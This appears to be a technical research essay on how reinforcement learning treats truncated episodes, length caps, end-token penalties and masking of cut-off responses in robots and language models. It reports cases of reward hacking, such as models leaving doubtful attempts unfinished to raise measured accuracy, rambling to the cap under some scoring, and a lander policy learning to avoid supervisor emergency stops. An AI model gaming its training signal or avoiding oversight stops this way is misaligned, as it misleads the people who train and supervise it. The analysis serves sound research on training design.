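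Both studies used 1,000-step limits, so length alone does not explain why they disagree, but the use of stored experience may. Pardo and colleagues argue that mishandling limits is especially harmful when an agent learns from stored experience, because how often each state precedes a timeout changes as the agent improves, and old records go out of date. In a gridworld where performance had deteriorated quickly as the store grew, bootstrapping at the limit made the size of the store almost irrelevant.

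Discounting also reduces the cutoff's effect on these robots. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at 37% and one 300 steps away at 5%, so the cutoff matters little for most of a 1,000-step episode. Language model training usually has no discounting, so a cutoff affects the value of the first token as much as that of the last. When Pardo and colleagues removed discounting from their deadline experiments, agents without a clock often failed drastically.

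### Ending early as an incentive

An agent's future reward is zero after termination, so positive rewards at each step give it a reason to delay the ending, and negative rewards give it a reason to end sooner. *DERAIL* (2020) tests this with a pair of tasks in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. When every reward is +1, the agent should keep moving between the first two states. When every reward is −1, it should end the episode immediately.

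The effect can be strong enough to look like successful imitation. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning in which a second network, the discriminator, rewards an agent for acting like an expert. One common formula for this reward is always positive. They tested the formula on the Hopper robot with an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same score, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because falling ended the episode and stopped the reward, which was enough to teach it to stay up.

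The same formula fails where the task is to finish quickly. In their small example, an expert passes through two states to a goal and earns about 0.77 under the discriminator's rewards, while an agent that doubles back once before finishing earns about 1.06. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, which has the opposite effect of making agents end their episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two faults survival bias and termination bias, and traces both to the same unstated zero at the end of an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues replace that zero with a learned reward for the state after the ending, so that the expert's behavior determines what an ending is worth.

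Designers of walking robots add such incentives on purpose. Reda and colleagues varied the bonus that a simulated walker received for each timestep it stayed upright. The default bonus of 1 worked far better than no bonus or a bonus of 5. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced in place and never took a step.

When each step carries a negative reward, ending in failure can score better than continuing. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that an agent may then return to that failure repeatedly. It proposes setting the value after an ending deliberately low, which amounts to a hand-added termination penalty.

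### Emergency stops with no penalty

In all of these cases, some visible reward made the ending worth seeking or avoiding. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) removes the reward for the ending. It studies robots whose supervisor can press an emergency stop. The method fine-tunes a partly competent policy with a reward of −1 for each stop and a second term that keeps the policy close to its original behavior.

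This test used a simulated lunar lander with a simulated supervisor and set the reward for a stop to zero. The policy then had nothing new to learn and should have stayed the same. But the software marked each stop as a termination, so the policy learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The second term in the method works like a stream of rewards for behaving as the original policy did. A stop ended that stream, and losing those rewards outweighed everything else in training.

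Their fix was to treat a stop as a truncation. If $e$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise, the target on a stop changes from $-e$ to

$$-e + \gamma V(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state in which the supervisor halted the lander. The stop now costs exactly what the designer assigned to it. In the main experiments, with this fix and the usual penalty of 1, the method landed successfully about 99% of the time, though those runs do not isolate the effect of the fix.

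The shaping theorem covers only rewards added to a fixed task, so it does not rule out this failure. Marking a stop as terminal changes the task itself, because it changes which states can follow which. Even if the penalties pass every test for harmlessness, an engineer can still change the best policy by choosing where episodes end.

### Whether a length cap belongs to the task

A language model ends its response by choosing a token, unlike a robot, which usually falls by accident. Yang and colleagues note that this makes episode length an output of the policy, so a model that gains from stopping early can do so at any point. The end token is a termination under any definition. A length cap is a deadline if the deployed model will have the same cap, but only a training convenience if users will get a higher one.

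*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took responses that six reasoning models had written with a limit of 256,000 tokens and then applied tighter limits, from 32,000 tokens down to 1,000. Accuracy dropped substantially under the tight limits, at very different rates across models. Without a tight limit, one model averaged 4,844 tokens per response and another averaged 18,099. The models wrote their responses before the tighter limits were applied, so a model that could see its limit might have lost less accuracy.

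Unlike a robot without a clock, a language model has access to elapsed time, because its state is the whole prefix, which contains its own length. Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is as good as remaining time if the limit never varies. So with a fixed cap, the prefix contains enough information to work out how close the cap is, provided that the network can count its tokens well enough to use it.

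Models adapt to length caps they aren't told about. *PAEC* used a cap of 3,072 tokens, and the share of cut-off responses fell during training. In *DLER* (2025), a cap was the only pressure on length, and responses still grew steadily shorter on average. Neither result shows that a model tracks how many tokens it has left, since writing less everywhere would produce the same trend.

A model cannot tell how close it is to being cut off when the token cap varies and the prompt does not state it. Suppose a model has written 7,800 tokens of a derivation. Half the time the cap is 8,000, which leaves too little room to finish, and half the time it is 32,000, where carrying on would succeed 90% of the time. Answering immediately succeeds 50% of the time. If the prompt states the cap, the model can answer immediately in the first case and carry on in the second, for an average success rate of 70%.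 Without that information, always carrying on succeeds 45% of the time and always answering immediately succeeds 50%, so the model learns to answer early and gives up most of the benefit of the larger cap.

Stating the budget in the prompt removes the ambiguity, but the model must also judge how much work is left. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this judgment in multi-turn agents. The model is given the number of tokens used in each turn and the total limit, and must either estimate a range for the tokens still needed or reply that finishing is impossible.

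People who evaluate models face the same choice as people who train them. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) observes that grading a cut-off answer as wrong records a failure the model may not have made. The same problem arises when a model acting as judge runs out of tokens before giving a verdict. To put an upper bound on the distortion, the paper recomputes its results with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats unfinished responses as a third outcome and records correctness only for finished ones. Training with a single numerical reward doesn't allow a separate third outcome, because an unfinished response must either receive a number or be left out of the update.

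### Three scores for one unfinished response

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A response reaches a cap of 8,000 tokens, and if allowed to continue, the model would reach the right answer 60% of the time. It could have stopped earlier and guessed, with a 40% chance of being right. The engineer might score the unfinished response as 0, as −1 to penalize it, or as 0.6, its estimated value.

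The table compares these choices. Its last column shows the advantage of each cut-off response, not divided by the standard deviation, for the earlier group of eight responses (four correct, two wrong and two cut off).

| Score at the cap | Reasoning on, compared with guessing | Advantage in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 worse | −0.50 |
| −1 | 1.4 worse | −1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 better | −0.05 |

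If users will face the same cap, the right score is 0. Recording 0.6 would train the model to prefer reasoning that runs out of room over a guess that sometimes helps. If users will have enough room for the response to finish, the right score is 0.6, and recording 0 would train the model to guess when it should have kept working. If they will have only a little more room, the right score is the chance of reaching a correct answer within that limit, which is between 0 and 0.6.

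A score of −1 for being cut off matches neither situation. An answer that the model is sure is wrong would score 0, a full point more than an unfinished derivation that would probably have succeeded. That would suit a designer if an unfinished response does more harm than a wrong one, perhaps because another program reads the output and breaks without a complete answer.

The effect of scoring cut-off responses 0 also depends on the reward scale. Suppose the engineer switches to +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones but leaves cut-off responses at 0. On a problem that the model gets right only 10% of the time, finishing earns −0.8 on average and hitting the cap earns 0, so the best policy is to ramble until the cap. This is termination bias again, but now the model gains by reaching the cutoff. Rescaling the rewards preserves the best policy only if the score for cut-off responses is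 rescaled too, in this case from 0 to −1.

### Training without a value estimate

PPO's value network could supply the 0.6 to record, but the software has to look it up in the right place. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library for computing advantages, notes that training data often stores episodes one after another, so the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the start of the next episode. His library requires the calling program to supply the correct value.

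GRPO has no value network, so at a cutoff it has no value estimate to bootstrap from. Like the older method REINFORCE, it works from the complete return, the total reward a response received. Pardo and colleagues point out that such methods avoid the leakage seen in the gridworld because they never copy value from one state to another. But a return that stops at the cap measures success at the capped task, so these methods optimize performance under the cap whether or not the cap is part of the task.

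The engineer then sets the missing score by hand, usually using the same number for every cut-off response. A derivation one line from its answer gets the same score as a text stuck in a loop, although the first might be worth 0.9 and the second almost nothing.

A simple alternative in robotics is to run episodes past their nominal limit until the reward still to come is too small to matter, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, its formula gives 459 extra steps. Without discounting, the formula gives no limit. Several methods for language models estimate the missing value in other ways.

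Even with a perfect value estimate at the cutoff, a length limit affects training differently for a language model than for a hopping robot. The robot's posture at step 200 is much like its posture at step 50, so what it learns early in an episode probably still applies after the limit. A response, however, never returns to an earlier prefix. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, training can teach a model to begin derivations longer than that well, but gives it no practice at finishing them. How well it finishes them depends on how far its skill carries over to lengths it never reached in training.

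## Penalties for responses without an end token

The practice of giving every unfinished response the same low score goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The model always wrote 24 tokens. To make the continuations easier for people to compare, the software cut each one at a period between tokens 16 and 24 and showed people only those that had such a period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without one received a fixed reward of −1. The same rule applied to summaries, but with a line break between tokens 55 and 75 instead of a period.

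According to *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of that code, the reward model scored the text, and the software then replaced the score with −1 if the period was missing or in the wrong place. All such texts therefore received the same reward, regardless of quality.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used an end token instead. The task was to write the best possible summary of a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that the released model's summaries always stayed under that limit and ended with the end token. It suggests that the same −1 rule may have caused this.

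The rule exists because reward models learn to give meaningful scores only at the end token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists the scores that one such model gave at every token of a summary. They lie between about −4 and −7 for most of the text, then rise to 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end token. If a length cap had cut this summary off halfway, the raw score would probably have been near −5, so replacing it with a penalty of −1 would have raised the score in this case.

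Later projects chose other values. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave responses cut off at 1,024 tokens "a large negative number", such as −10. None of the other open-source implementations in its comparison had such a rule. *Tulu 3* (2024) also used −10, in training where a correct answer earned 10 and a wrong one 0. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) gave −2 to responses that hit the token limit.

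### Three library options

Engineers often get the rule from a software library, such as Hugging Face's TRL. An older version of TRL's documentation, *PPOv2 Trainer*, describes an option that replaces the score of an unfinished response with a fixed value. The current option, described in *PPO Trainer*, subtracts a fixed amount from the score instead. It is off by default, but the documentation recommends it and the example commands set it to 1.0. Its stated purposes are to encourage responses shorter than the maximum length and to help the model write more coherently.

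NVIDIA's NeMo RL library multiplies the reward for a truncated response by a number from 0 to 1. According to *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, 0 removes the reward and 1 leaves it unchanged. The example configuration uses 0.

These options can rank the same responses differently. The last two columns show the score each option gives a cut-off response whose raw score is 4 or −5.

| Option | Operation | Setting | 4 becomes | −5 becomes |
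|---|---|---|---|---|
| `non_eos_penalty` (older TRL) | Replace | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| `missing_eos_penalty` (current TRL) | Subtract | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| `stop_properly_penalty_coef` (NeMo RL) | Multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtraction makes the result depend on the raw score again, which replacement was meant to avoid. With a penalty of 1, a truncated text that the reward model rates at 4 still gets 3 and beats a finished response that scores 2. If the raw score is −5, subtraction lowers it to −6, which is much harsher than replacement. An engineer who moves from the older TRL option to the current one and keeps the number 1 may therefore change the incentive considerably.

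Multiplying a response's score by a number below 1 penalizes the response only if the score is positive. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, multiplying by 0 never raises a score. But if wrong answers score −1, multiplying by 0 raises the score of a wrong, cut-off response from −1 to 0.

### When finishing pays

Suppose a correct answer pays 1, a wrong one pays $w$ and a cut-off response pays $-c$. A model that would be right with probability $p$ can either finish or run on until the cap. Finishing has the higher expected reward when

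$$p + (1-p)\,w > -c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{-c - w}{1 - w}.$$

The right-hand side is the finishing threshold, the chance of success above which the model should answer.

| Wrong answer | Cut-off response | Finishing pays when the chance of success is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0 |
| −1 | 0 | above 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | above 25% |
| −1 | −1 | above 0 |
| 0 | −1 | anything, even 0 |

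With scores of +1, −1 and 0, the optimal policy therefore rambles until the cap on every problem where its chance of success is below 50%. If the problems vary in difficulty, it answers the easier ones and runs on with the rest. Exams that deduct points for wrong answers similarly encourage students to leave questions blank, and a designer might want a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. But running to the cap uses more tokens than any other way of declining, and users would receive thousands of tokens instead of a short "I don't know".

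An engineer can remove the incentive to run on by scoring a cut-off response no higher than a wrong answer. The reward in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) nearly meets this condition. A response without an end token scores −0.5, and wrong answers score between −1.0 and −0.5, with short ones scoring lowest. A wrong answer of at least 3,702 tokens has no length penalty, so it also scores −0.5. A model that is unlikely to answer correctly therefore scores higher by writing at least 3,702 tokens than by guessing immediately. It gains nothing by continuing to the cap of 31,744, because finishing with a wrong answer earns the same score. This assumes correct formatting, since misusing the tags around its reasoning lowers the score to −1.0.

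If an unfinished response in *Tulu 3* scores −10 in total, it scores as far below a wrong answer as a wrong answer does below a correct one. Dividing all the scores by 10 gives the last row of the table. With these scores, the model should finish even when its answer is certain to be wrong.

### The same −1 on different score scales

A learned reward model does not assign fixed scores to correct and wrong responses. If the best finished response the language model can write to a prompt has an expected score below $-c$, running on without an end token scores better. The effect of a fixed −1 therefore depends on the scores the reward model gives to finished responses.

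Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward model so that the original language model's samples had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of those samples score below −1, which is one standard deviation below average.

The summarization projects set only the average, by giving the human-written reference summaries a mean score of 0. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* did this for reward models of three sizes and then reported their scores on a separate set of comparison data:

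| Size of reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Position of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 deviations below the mean |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 below |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 below |

The table averages four training runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the mean score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.4. A run one standard deviation below the average would have a mean score of about −1.5, so an unfinished summary, scored at −1, would score higher than a typical finished one.

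Scores also vary from post to post. For one Reddit post, the largest reward model gave −1.66 to the human-written summary and −3.42 to a summary a small model wrote before reinforcement learning. If the small model had run past the limit and received −1, it would have scored 2.4 points higher. After reinforcement learning, it wrote a finished summary that scored 2.87, so finishing is still the best policy for this post. But a model that starts at −3.42 might first learn to run past the limit, because its finished responses score worse than −1.

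Part of this variation may come from the arbitrary offset that human comparisons leave in each prompt's scores. A replacement score of −1 doesn't adjust for that offset. Suppose the best finished summary of a post should score 1, but the reward model scores every summary of that post 3 points too low. The best summary then scores −2, which is below −1, so omitting the end token becomes the best policy for that post alone. An engineer could avoid this by setting the replacement score a fixed distance below the score of the worst finished response to the same prompt, which requires sampling several responses per prompt.

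A much larger penalty is a simpler precaution. In the same comparison data, the lowest scores averaged −5.5, −5.0 and −3.0 for the three sizes of reward model, so a penalty of −10 would be below all of them. Ivison and colleagues note that reward models can have very different output ranges, but that their training was quite robust to this. They don't connect this to the size of the penalty, though a penalty below the scores of nearly all finished responses would help explain it.

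Both projects used a KL strength of 0.05. At that strength, a 1-point gap in score reduces the optimal policy's odds of producing an unfinished response by a factor of almost 500 million. If good finished responses score above 0, lowering the score for unfinished responses from −1 to −10 therefore makes almost no further difference to how often the optimal policy is cut off.

The size of the penalty can still affect learning, because PPO software commonly divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Suppose each advantage is the score minus the batch average, and 60 of the 64 responses in a batch finish, with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the four cut-off responses score −1, the standard deviation of the whole batch stays at about 1. If they score −10, it rises to about 2.6. A one-point difference in score between two finished responses then becomes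 a difference of only 0.38 in normalized advantage, instead of 1, which weakens the signal about which finished responses were better.

### Ending early to be safe

A large penalty also changes what the model should do when it can't predict how long its response will be. Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and the model has to decide when to stop reasoning and write up its answer. Accuracy rises linearly with reasoning, from 40% with none to 90% after 8,000 tokens. The write-up takes 1,000 tokens on average, but its length follows an exponential distribution, so a few write-ups are several times longer.

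If the model reserves $s$ tokens for the write-up, it finishes with probability $F(s) = 1 - e^{-s/1000}$, and a finished answer is correct with probability $a(s) = 0.9 - 0.0000625\,s$. With wrong answers at 0, the expected reward is

$$F(s)\,a(s) - \big(1 - F(s)\big)\,c.$$

Reserving one more token rescues a few write-ups that the cap would have cut off. Each rescue is worth $a(s) + c$, because it gains the value of an answer and avoids the penalty. The price is slightly lower accuracy on every answer that would have finished anyway. The best reserve is where the two balance:

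| Penalty $c$ | Reasoning tokens | Cut off | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,450 | 7.8% | 68% |
| 1 | 4,670 | 3.6% | 67% |
| 10 | 2,860 | 0.6% | 58% |

Raising the penalty improves the completion rate but lowers accuracy, so tracking only the completion rate would hide the loss. With no penalty, the cap cuts off about one in thirteen of the optimal policy's responses, because preventing those failures would lose more correct answers than it would gain. A penalty of 1 halves the number of cut-off responses and lowers accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. A penalty of 10 nearly eliminates them, but the model stops reasoning after about half as many tokens as before, and accuracy falls by more than ten percentage points.

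The loss comes from uncertainty about length. If every write-up took exactly 1,000 tokens, the model would reserve 1,000 whatever the penalty, and its accuracy would not change. A fixed penalty should therefore do little harm when the reasoning ends in a short, regular answer, such as a single number, and more harm when the answer is a program or a proof.

### Declaring unfinished answers worthless

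One defense of the penalty is that an answer without an ending is worthless, so giving it a low score doesn't change the task. If so, the penalty is part of the task reward, and the optimal policy in training is also the one the designer wants.

That can be true only if an unfinished response scores the same as a worthless finished one. This score would be 0 where correct answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, and −1 where they get +1 and −1. The −0.5 in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* meets this condition for all wrong answers except short ones. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* gives −2 for reaching the token limit, for an empty answer and for a wrong format, so it treats all three as equally unusable. The −10 in *Tulu 3* does not meet the condition, because an unfinished answer scores 10 points less than a wrong one. On the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used, −1 is too high for a worthless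 text, since a fair share of ordinary samples would score lower.

The unfinished response must also be worthless to its reader. In the summarization work, the researchers made a 48-token limit part of the task, so a summary that breaks off there has failed. But a chat answer that breaks off after 1,024 tokens may already contain most of what the reader asked for, and a derivation that stops at a training cap may have room to finish after training.

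The stated purposes of the penalty go beyond this defense. *Tulu 3* uses it to encourage the model to always complete its responses, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists concise writing as one of the penalty's two purposes. A designer may well want these behaviors, but then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a certain completion rate or length. A round penalty like −1 or −10 sets that tradeoff without anyone having considered it.

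### What measurements exist

No one appears to have compared runs that differ only in this penalty. The experiments in *Tulu 3* vary the KL penalty's strength, the value network's starting point, the use of reward model scores and the starting model, but not the −10. Hugging Face reports that an AI judge preferred the summaries of a model trained with a penalty of 1.0 in 64.7% of cases, against 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning, but that difference reflects the whole training method. An earlier run with the replacement option reached 52.8%, but a different judge rated it, so the two results don't show which option is better.

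The high completion rates could also come from using separate tokens for padding and for ending a text. Training software pads short texts to a common length, and many engineers use the end token as padding. The software then ignores the real end tokens along with the padding, so the model doesn't learn to stop. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* used separate tokens and reports that its final model always learned to end its summaries. It credits the separate tokens, although it also used the −1 rule. A team whose model keeps reaching the cap should probably check its padding before adding a penalty.

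There is also little sign that a fixed penalty makes writing concise. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tended to write summaries close to the length limit, and their reward model was biased toward length. When people edited a summary to make it better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A score that rises with length but drops sharply at the limit favors responses that end just before the limit. If that project did use the −1 rule, the rule kept summaries within the limit but didn't make them short.

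The closest controlled test, in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), concerns a different penalty. The paper trained a model to name the emotions that a person expresses, and the model began to list redundant words because each extra word was another chance to match the right answer. Three penalties of increasing strictness all stopped the overlong lists. Performance was 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with the mildest, middle and strictest penalties. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate. Since the performance measure favors longer lists, some of the 0.3 to 0.8 point drop may come from the lists being shorter rather than from the model recognizing emotions less accurately.

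## Counting cut-off responses as failures, or leaving them out

Most training on problems with checkable answers has no special penalty for a missing end token. It uses the zero rule, so a cut-off response, which usually has no final answer to check, scores the same as a wrong one. A model can then score higher by finishing more often, even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

Some engineers object that a cut-off response may contain good reasoning, so they mask it instead of counting it as a failure. The equal-penalty test doesn't cover masking, so masking's effect on the best policy has to be derived separately. That effect depends a lot on where in the calculation the mask is applied.

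### Finishing more often and answering better

In a model with a length cap, the expected reward has two factors. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,P(x)\,A(x)\,],$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that a response to prompt $x$ finishes within the cap and $A(x)$ is the accuracy of the responses that do finish. ($A$ stands for accuracy throughout this section, not for advantage.)

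Suppose 60% of responses finish and 75% of those are correct. The expected reward is then 0.45. If the model learned to answer perfectly whenever it finished, the reward would rise to 0.60. If it instead learned to finish 90% of the time at the same accuracy, the reward would rise to 0.675. When the cap cuts off many responses, finishing more often can raise the reward more than any possible improvement in the answers.

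Something like this happened when He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. They set the cap at 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at the start of training. Over the first 100 steps, the training reward rose, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Nearly all of this gain in reward came from a drop in the share of cut-off responses. The finished responses started to get more accurate only after step 100.

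Part of the fall in accuracy may come from a change in which responses finish. Early on, the responses that fit under the cap were probably those to easier problems. Once the model also finished its responses to harder problems, the wrong answers among them would have lowered the average, even if the model got no worse at any single problem.

### The Skywork ablation

He and colleagues then tested whether masking would direct training toward better answers. They compared three versions of GRPO on the same starting model, with the 8,000-token cap and 16 responses per prompt:

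- **No mask.** A cut-off response scores 0 and counts like any other response.
- **Mask before the average.** The software removes cut-off responses first and then compares each finished response with the average of the finished ones.
- **Mask after the average.** Cut-off responses count as zeros in the group average, but the software then sets their own advantages to 0, so their tokens get no update.

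| | Share of responses cut off | Training accuracy, all responses | Accuracy among finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply, early on |
| Mask before | Rose | Fell | Rose |
| Mask after | In between | Rose | Fell sharply, early on |

Masking before the average made finished responses more accurate, as intended. But the model finished less and less often, and its overall accuracy in training declined. He and colleagues say this appears to be a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model raised the quantity it was trained to increase without doing the task better.

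They then tested all three models on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, with a 32,000-token limit that most responses fit under. All three reached the same accuracy. Masking gave no benefit with the larger limit, and the unmasked version used far fewer tokens, so they left the mask out of their final recipe. In their main 7B model, the unmasked first stage cut the average response on those problems from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 under the same limit, while accuracy stayed about the same as before training.

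That last detail makes the tie less informative, because if training at 8,000 tokens didn't improve accuracy at 32,000 under any of the rules, the experiment had little chance of revealing a difference between them. The experiment does show that the zero rule didn't visibly harm accuracy at 32,000 tokens, which was the main worry about that rule.

### What each rule trains the model to do

The pattern in the ablation follows from a short derivation, which is worked out here and does not come from the Skywork report. The derivation ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation, assumes large groups, and weights every token equally.

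Take a single prompt, with finishing probability $P$ and accuracy $A$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to move the model's weights to raise a quantity fastest. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)],$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline and the average runs over the responses that the software keeps. Two facts are enough to evaluate it. Averaging $R\,\nabla \log \pi$ gives $\nabla(PA)$, whether or not the cut-off responses are included, since their reward is 0. Averaging $\nabla \log \pi$ alone gives 0 over all responses, but $\nabla P$ over the finished ones.

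With no mask, the baseline drops out and the update is the gradient of the expected reward:

$$\nabla(PA) = P\,\nabla A + A\,\nabla P.$$

If the mask comes before the average, only finished responses remain and their average reward is $A$:

$$\nabla(PA) - A\,\nabla P = P\,\nabla A.$$

If the mask comes after the average, only finished responses remain but the baseline is still $PA$:

$$\nabla(PA) - PA\,\nabla P = P\,\nabla A + A(1 - P)\,\nabla P.$$

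The term $P\,\nabla A$, which improves the answers, is the same in all three. Masking therefore doesn't make the model learn accuracy any faster. It removes some or all of the pressure to finish. (Software that divides the update by the number of surviving tokens does make each surviving token count for more, but it scales both terms alike.)

Masking cut-off responses before the average removes the pressure to finish, while masking them after it leaves a fraction $1 - P$ of that pressure, where $P$ is the fraction of responses that finish. If the cap cuts off 40% of responses, 40% of the pressure remains, and this share shrinks as the model learns to finish.

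One can also ask when a half-written attempt should be brought to an end, as with the finishing threshold for fixed penalties. An attempt that runs to the cap gets no update under either mask. One that finishes gets its reward minus the baseline. So finishing pays when the attempt's chance of success is above the baseline:

| Rule | Average update | Finishing pays when the chance of success is above |
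|---|---|---|
| No mask | $P\,\nabla A + A\,\nabla P$ | 0 |
| Mask before | $P\,\nabla A$ | $A$, the accuracy of finished responses |
| Mask after | $P\,\nabla A + A(1-P)\,\nabla P$ | $PA$, the average reward of the whole group |

When cut-off responses are masked before the average is computed, the model does better by not finishing any attempt with a below-average chance of success. As it stops finishing those attempts, the average rises, and some attempts that used to be above it are now below. If this continues to its end, the model finishes only when it is as confident as it ever gets on that problem.

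Suppose half of the attempts at a problem look promising by the midpoint and would succeed 90% of the time, while the other half would succeed 40% of the time. Finishing every attempt gives an expected reward of 0.65. Finishing only the promising ones lowers the expected reward to 0.45 but raises accuracy among finished responses from 65% to 90%. Masking before the average trains the model to maximize that accuracy. Masking after the average leads to the same behavior in this example, but more slowly. Its threshold starts at 0.65 and falls to 0.45 once the model abandons the weaker attempts, which is still above their expected reward of 0.40.

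A real model can only partly tell which attempts are going well, so the effect should be weaker in practice. It still fits what He and colleagues saw, and may also explain why the higher accuracy at 8,000 tokens did not persist at 32,000. If a model looks more accurate because it leaves its doubtful attempts unfinished, it loses that advantage once those attempts have enough tokens to finish.

The updates also differ when one set of weights has to serve many prompts. The unmasked update follows the gradient of the average of $PA$ over all prompts, so its optimal policy is well defined. Neither masked update is the gradient of any overall score built from the finishing rates and accuracies. Whether masking preserves the best policy therefore has no clean answer, because there is no single training reward whose best policy one could compare.

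### One group of eight

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, three are correct, two are wrong and three hit the cap. The average reward over all eight is 3/8, or 0.375. The average over the five that finished is 3/5, or 0.6.

| | No mask | Mask before | Mask after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct response | +0.625 | +0.400 | +0.625 |
| Each wrong response | −0.375 | −0.600 | −0.375 |
| Each cut-off response | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
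| Total over the five that finished | +1.125 | 0 | +1.125 |

With no mask, a wrong answer and a cut-off response get the same advantage. If masking happens before averaging, a wrong answer becomes the worst possible outcome, with an advantage 0.6 lower than that of a cut-off response. This creates an unintended incentive much like that of scoring correct answers +1, wrong answers −1 and cut-off responses 0.

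The bottom row shows the pressure to finish. Without a mask, the finished responses gain 1.125 in total and the cut-off ones lose the same amount. Masking before computing the average brings both totals to zero. Masking afterward removes the loss for cut-off responses but keeps the gain for finished ones.

### The dispute over masking

Masking became well known through *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its default setup penalized truncated responses. The paper argues that this adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long, which can make the reward a misleading signal of whether the reasoning was valid. Masking truncated responses, which the paper calls overlong filtering, made training much more stable. Adding it to plain GRPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%.

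The low reward for a cut-off response is noise only if the finished model will be allowed longer responses than the training cap permits. Even then, masking removes the penalty from bad responses as well as from sound reasoning that needed a few more tokens. *DAPO* reports that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words.

The six-point gain is evidence that filtering helps, but the finished recipe doesn't seem to depend on it. Most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of the software library that the project used. The stated reason is that filtering overlaps with the recipe's graded penalty on long responses. The paper's table gives a different impression, since it adds one technique after another and ends at 50%, as though filtering stayed in throughout. The published code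 also omits filtering, and a reproduction with that code reached 52%.

The pseudonymous developer kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, objects to that explanation and to masking in general. A length penalty lowers the reward for long responses, so training moves away from them, whereas a mask only leaves them out of training. In kalomaze's words, masking "is the absence of pressure", and the model need not avoid any situation that is masked. Users do not filter out the responses that run too long, so the outcomes the model is trained on differ from those it produces in use. Hard problems usually need longer reasoning, so the masked responses are mostly attempts at hard problems.

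Kalomaze considers the strongest argument for using both techniques together, which is that the penalty might shorten responses until the mask rarely applies. But the penalty may be too weak for that, and many public implementations leave it out.

Another of kalomaze's complaints is that *DAPO* computes the group average before masking, so the masked responses still affect every other response's advantage. The derivation confirms this mismatch and shows that it is why the update no longer follows the expected reward. But the mismatch also keeps some pressure to finish, because zeros from cut-off responses lower the average and so raise the advantage of every response that finished. The claim that masking applies no pressure is exactly right only if the masking comes first. *DAPO* scores wrong and cut-off responses at −1 instead of 0, which doubles the update without changing its direction.

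Kalomaze's cautionary example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that called overlong filtering essential to stability. Its team later found that rewards went up while scores on separate tests got worse. They attributed this to small batches and reported that increasing the batch size from 32 prompts to 128 solved the problem. Kalomaze reads the same plots differently, because one of the larger-batch runs also appears to be heading for collapse, but admits that there are too many confounding factors to prove that masking was at fault.

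### Direct comparisons and a stalled run

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle on which models often exceed the cap, here 3,072 tokens. They ran the rest of the *DAPO* recipe with overlong filtering, with the graded penalty and with neither. Neither technique helped, and filtering produced the longest responses. They suggest this was probably because the model no longer lost anything by exceeding the cap.

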